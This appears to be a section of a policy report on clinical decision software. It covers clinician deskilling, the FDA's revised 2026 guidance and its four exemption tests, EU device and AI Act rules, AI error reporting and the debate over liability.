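All three forms need people who can still recognise a wrong answer, and regular use of a machine might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy rather than calculation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

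The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also covered only a few months, which is too short to show whether the skill comes back with practice. Visual search is a different skill from working out a dose, and there doesn't seem to be an equally direct study of clinical formulas.

Clinicians lose little if they can no longer add up a formula's points themselves, except when the computers are down. Knowing roughly what the answer should be is much more important. The maternity sister who phoned the Sheffield laboratory in 2000 couldn't have recalculated a Down's risk, but she knew that the figure for an older woman was far too low. Someone who had only ever seen the faulty program's results might not have phoned.

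Hospitals can keep that ability in use by having clinicians estimate the score or dose before seeing the machine's result, which gives them regular practice and leaves a record of every disagreement. The experiment with 46 physicians suggests that this isn't enough by itself, since the physicians had already committed to an answer and still abandoned a correct one about a third of the time. The software could also send large disagreements to a second person, so that the first doesn't switch answers without review.

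Hospitals could also measure how well their staff check by planting known errors in the records of invented patients, such as a creatinine value in the wrong unit or a tenfold dose, and counting how many the staff catch. If a ward catches 12 of 20 in a drill, its managers know that a signature on the screen is about as reliable as it was in Sweden.

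## The rules on which decision software must be reviewed

Whether a regulator reviews decision software before hospitals use it depends on how the law classifies the software. In the United States, the FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device and reviews much of it before sale. Hospitals can use other decision software without FDA review. Congress set the boundary between the two categories in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. This guidance isn't binding, but companies use it to judge which products the agency will take action against.

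### Four tests for exemption

Decision software falls outside device regulation only if it passes all four tests below. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the FDA's full text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

- Signals. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor such as ECG leads.
- Information. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a blood pressure, a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
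- Support. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment. Software that advises patients fails.
- Review. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The signals test depends partly on how frequent the measurements are. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as information but a stream of readings from a sensor under the skin as a pattern. It also treats hourly oximeter readings as a pattern, yet it would exempt software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. It acknowledges a continuum and sets no cut-off. A program that scores one set of vital signs could therefore pass this test, while one that tracks them hourly would fail.

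To pass the review test, a developer should state who the software is for, list its inputs, and describe in plain language how it works and how well it did in validation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs. One of the FDA's examples is a program that was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the test because doctors can't see which inputs it takes from the record, whether the developers kept training and test data separate, or which variables led to the recommendation.

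### What changed in January 2026

Software companies disliked the previous version of the guidance, issued in 2022. In February 2023, an industry group called the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw it, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026). The agency refused in January 2025 and defended its position, then relaxed parts of the guidance a year later without asking for public comment.

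The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. Under the 2022 text, such software failed the support test because it didn't offer the doctor a list. The FDA still considers it a device, but doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA can later decide to enforce the rules, which would be harder if it had declared the software exempt.

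The FDA has also relaxed its treatment of risk scores. In 2022 it wrote that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed the support test. It has since deleted that sentence and now lists several risk scores among the products it will tolerate, including one that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. A ten-year risk score like QRISK2 would probably qualify too.

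Developers can also disclose less, since a summary of the general approach may now be enough to explain an algorithm. The FDA wants them to put the most relevant details first to avoid overloading the reader.

### Does urgent software still need review?

Law firms disagree about the passages on urgent decisions and automation bias, which the FDA placed under the support test in 2022. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed both passages, which would let more software avoid being classed as a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) also reports that the FDA removed the discussion of automation bias and no longer excludes software just because it is time-critical.

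The text of the guidance contradicts them. The FDA moved both passages to the review test. It writes there that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not pass, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation, and it defines automation bias a few paragraphs later. Software has to pass all four tests, so it makes no practical difference which one it fails. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the approach to time-critical software remains the same, and Gonzalez and Newberger write that the move "doesn't change anything".

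The FDA's editing may have caused some of the confusion. Another article in the National Law Review pointed out that the 6 January version still mentioned urgent decisions in one place under the support test, and described this as a likely oversight. The agency deleted that mention on 29 January. But in its worked examples, urgent software still fails both tests, including a program that sounds an alarm for sepsis. On this reading, the Epic Sepsis Model would be a device.

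What counts as urgent is less clear. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device. The FDA tolerates software that helps with planning before a lung transplant by estimating the risk of death within 90 days of the operation. A program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings is also a device, but the FDA gives no time frame for that prediction. A developer whose model forecasts deterioration over the next week therefore can't tell from the examples alone how the FDA would treat it.

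### A defibrillator, a calculator and a language model

The tests give clear answers for the first two machines in this table and a less tidy one for the last.

| Test | Defibrillator | Calculator with typed laboratory values | Language model that reads a monitor and recommends a drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals | fails, analyses the ECG | passes with single results | probably fails |
| Information | fails, the ECG is a signal | passes | fails if the screen image counts as a medical image |
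| Support | fails, directs a shock | passes, or gets the FDA's tolerance for a single recommendation | fails, with tolerance only if one drug is appropriate |
| Review | fails, no time to check | passes if it shows its basis and the decision can wait | fails if the decision is urgent |
| Result | device | usually exempt | almost certainly a device |

An AED would remain a device even if the FDA dropped its concern about urgency, because it analyses an ECG and its user is often a bystander rather than a health professional.

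For example, a pharmacist might enter a patient's age, weight and creatinine into a calculator that estimates kidney clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. The screen shows the formula next to the result, so anyone trained to use it can check the answer in a minute. The same arithmetic can lose its exemption in other circumstances. In one FDA example, software recommends an antidote based on a patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood level of digoxin, a heart drug. Every input is ordinary information, but the software is a device because the decision is urgent. An insulin dose calculator for patients is also a device.

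Whether a language model must be reviewed depends largely on its input. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if someone analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. Read literally, that includes a phone photo of a bedside monitor. A company could object that the photo only conveys numbers, which would be ordinary information if a nurse typed them in, and no example in the guidance settles the question. That argument is weaker if the model reads the screen continuously, because repeated readings form a pattern.

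If a doctor typed in a cholesterol result and asked the same model for a list of suitable drugs, the software might pass every test, but it would have to identify its sources and show how they apply to the patient. A fluent explanation may not be enough, because the reasons a language model gives aren't necessarily what produced its answer.

The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, but its explanation of the tests mentions AI only once, as one of the methods a label might describe. Covington lists chatbots for clinicians among the products whose regulatory treatment remains unclear.

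### The case for looser rules and the case against

Supporters have a good argument about single recommendations. Covington notes that the 2022 rule seemed to make developers offer a list even when only one choice was right, which would add worse options to the screen. Lists aren't necessarily safer, since the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses from GPT-4 were the most likely to follow a wrong one. Sheppard Mullin adds that companies will be able to bring products to market faster and more cheaply.

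Some lawyers think the rules are still too strict. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single engineering paper from 2004. The FDA could have cited better evidence, such as the experiments with ECGs and language models, although few of those experiments tested whether time pressure makes doctors more likely to follow wrong advice.

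Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. They ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

The QRISK2 fault in SystmOne lends some support to that worry. The fault lasted for seven years partly because the score predicts ten-year risk and no decision based on it is urgent, which also makes the score look harmless. The review test would not necessarily have exposed the fault, because nothing in the program showed that a diagnosis was missing. A device review might also have missed it, but the company would have had to document how it tested the software. The FDA's tolerance seems reasonable for a program that only adds up typed values, but less so for one that takes its inputs from the patient's record.

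Arnold & Porter observes that the FDA issued the changes under rules meant for minor revisions, and that opponents might challenge them in court for lack of public comment. The firm says the choice of rules could also mean that the agency didn't consider the changes very big.

### Proposals for generative models and robots

The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI. According to Covington, the discussion paper the agency published in August 2026 places software on two scales. One is how strongly the output steers the user toward an action, or whether the software acts by itself. The other is how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. A model that suggests reading a guideline would rank low on both scales, and one that changes an insulin dose would rank high. This approach would suit language models better than four pass-or-fail tests, since the same model can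 do both jobs.

Generative AI devices are harder to test than a formula like NEWS2, because a tester can check every combination of NEWS2 bands but not every possible patient note. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that the usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical when the range of both is so large.

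The paper also asks about systems that take several steps and use other software on their own. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes another idea, a voluntary "master file". The developer of a general model could give the FDA confidential information about it, and companies that build devices on the model could refer to that file in their applications. This would help because a device company often knows little about how its supplier trained the model. Comments on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October, and the paper changes no rules.

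FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a two-day workshop, starting on 2 December, on robots that act autonomously or under remote control. The workshop does not directly concern software that calculates a score or recommends a drug, though the questions overlap when a machine both decides and acts.

### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the four-test exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The kidney calculator that is usually exempt in the United States would need this assessment in Europe if its purpose is to guide drug doses. Software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it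 could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation lists automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems as examples of class III.

Many older products don't yet have to comply. Devices that met the previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions. These devices include some calculators that their makers were allowed to certify themselves.

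The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act names automation bias as something the people overseeing the system should be aware of. Rules written entirely by people, such as the NEWS2 chart, generally don't count as AI under the act.

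These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to put some medical software in lower classes and to exempt devices from most of the AI Act's direct duties. So Europe's written rules are stricter than those of the United States, but some haven't taken effect and may never do so in their present form.

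### Error reports after release

A US manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must report it to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to. This system produced much of the public information about the faulty glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

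If a company finds that its exempt calculator has been giving wrong scores, device law doesn't require it to tell the FDA. If the software is merely tolerated by the agency, the company has a legal duty to report the problem, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce it. The January guidance therefore affects what regulators learn about software after release as well as what they review beforehand.

Voluntary schemes could fill part of the gap. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, has run a free and confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 it explicitly opened the network to reports of errors by AI tools, including errors that staff caught in time. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and publish a warning if they identify a hazard. The network covers chatbots and note-taking software as well as devices.

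In an ECRI survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. About 11 people (9%) reported that an error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to give a rate for hospitals in general. The 35% who weren't sure may be the more important result, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

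Reports also can't show how often a tool fails, since nobody counts the uses that went well. Ten reports about a program in 1,000 hospitals could reflect a lower failure rate than two about a program in five hospitals. The FDA has contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

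Schabacker also wants hospitals to settle in advance who can override a tool, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides that it is safe to restart. In Britain, the MHRA told TPP to switch off its QRISK2 calculator in 2016. An American hospital using exempt software may have to decide whether to switch it off without a regulator's help.

### Liability when a patient is harmed

Leaving the final decision to a doctor helps software avoid FDA review, and it can also protect the developer in court. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

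The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change how this responsibility is shared. In an issue brief from late October 2026, it assigned separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the brief also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer pay for a vendor's mistake. The AMA argues that doctors can't be expected to prevent harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and use, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

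In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the errors. In one of its examples, a product recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check the inputs.

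The AMA is lobbying for its own members, but its example is realistic. GPs who used SystmOne had little reason to suspect that the program was misreading diagnosis codes, whereas TPP could have tested for it. Putting the cost on whoever can most easily find a fault would give them a reason to look. Bettelheim reports that hospitals also generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes post-release monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

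Broad legal protection for doctors who use software "as intended" could weaken their incentive to check its recommendations. But the protection may be narrower than it seems, because exempt software is intended for professionals who can review the recommendation and don't rely mainly on it. A doctor who accepted a wrong dose without looking at the inputs might not be covered, and a court would have to decide how much checking was reasonable on a busy ward.
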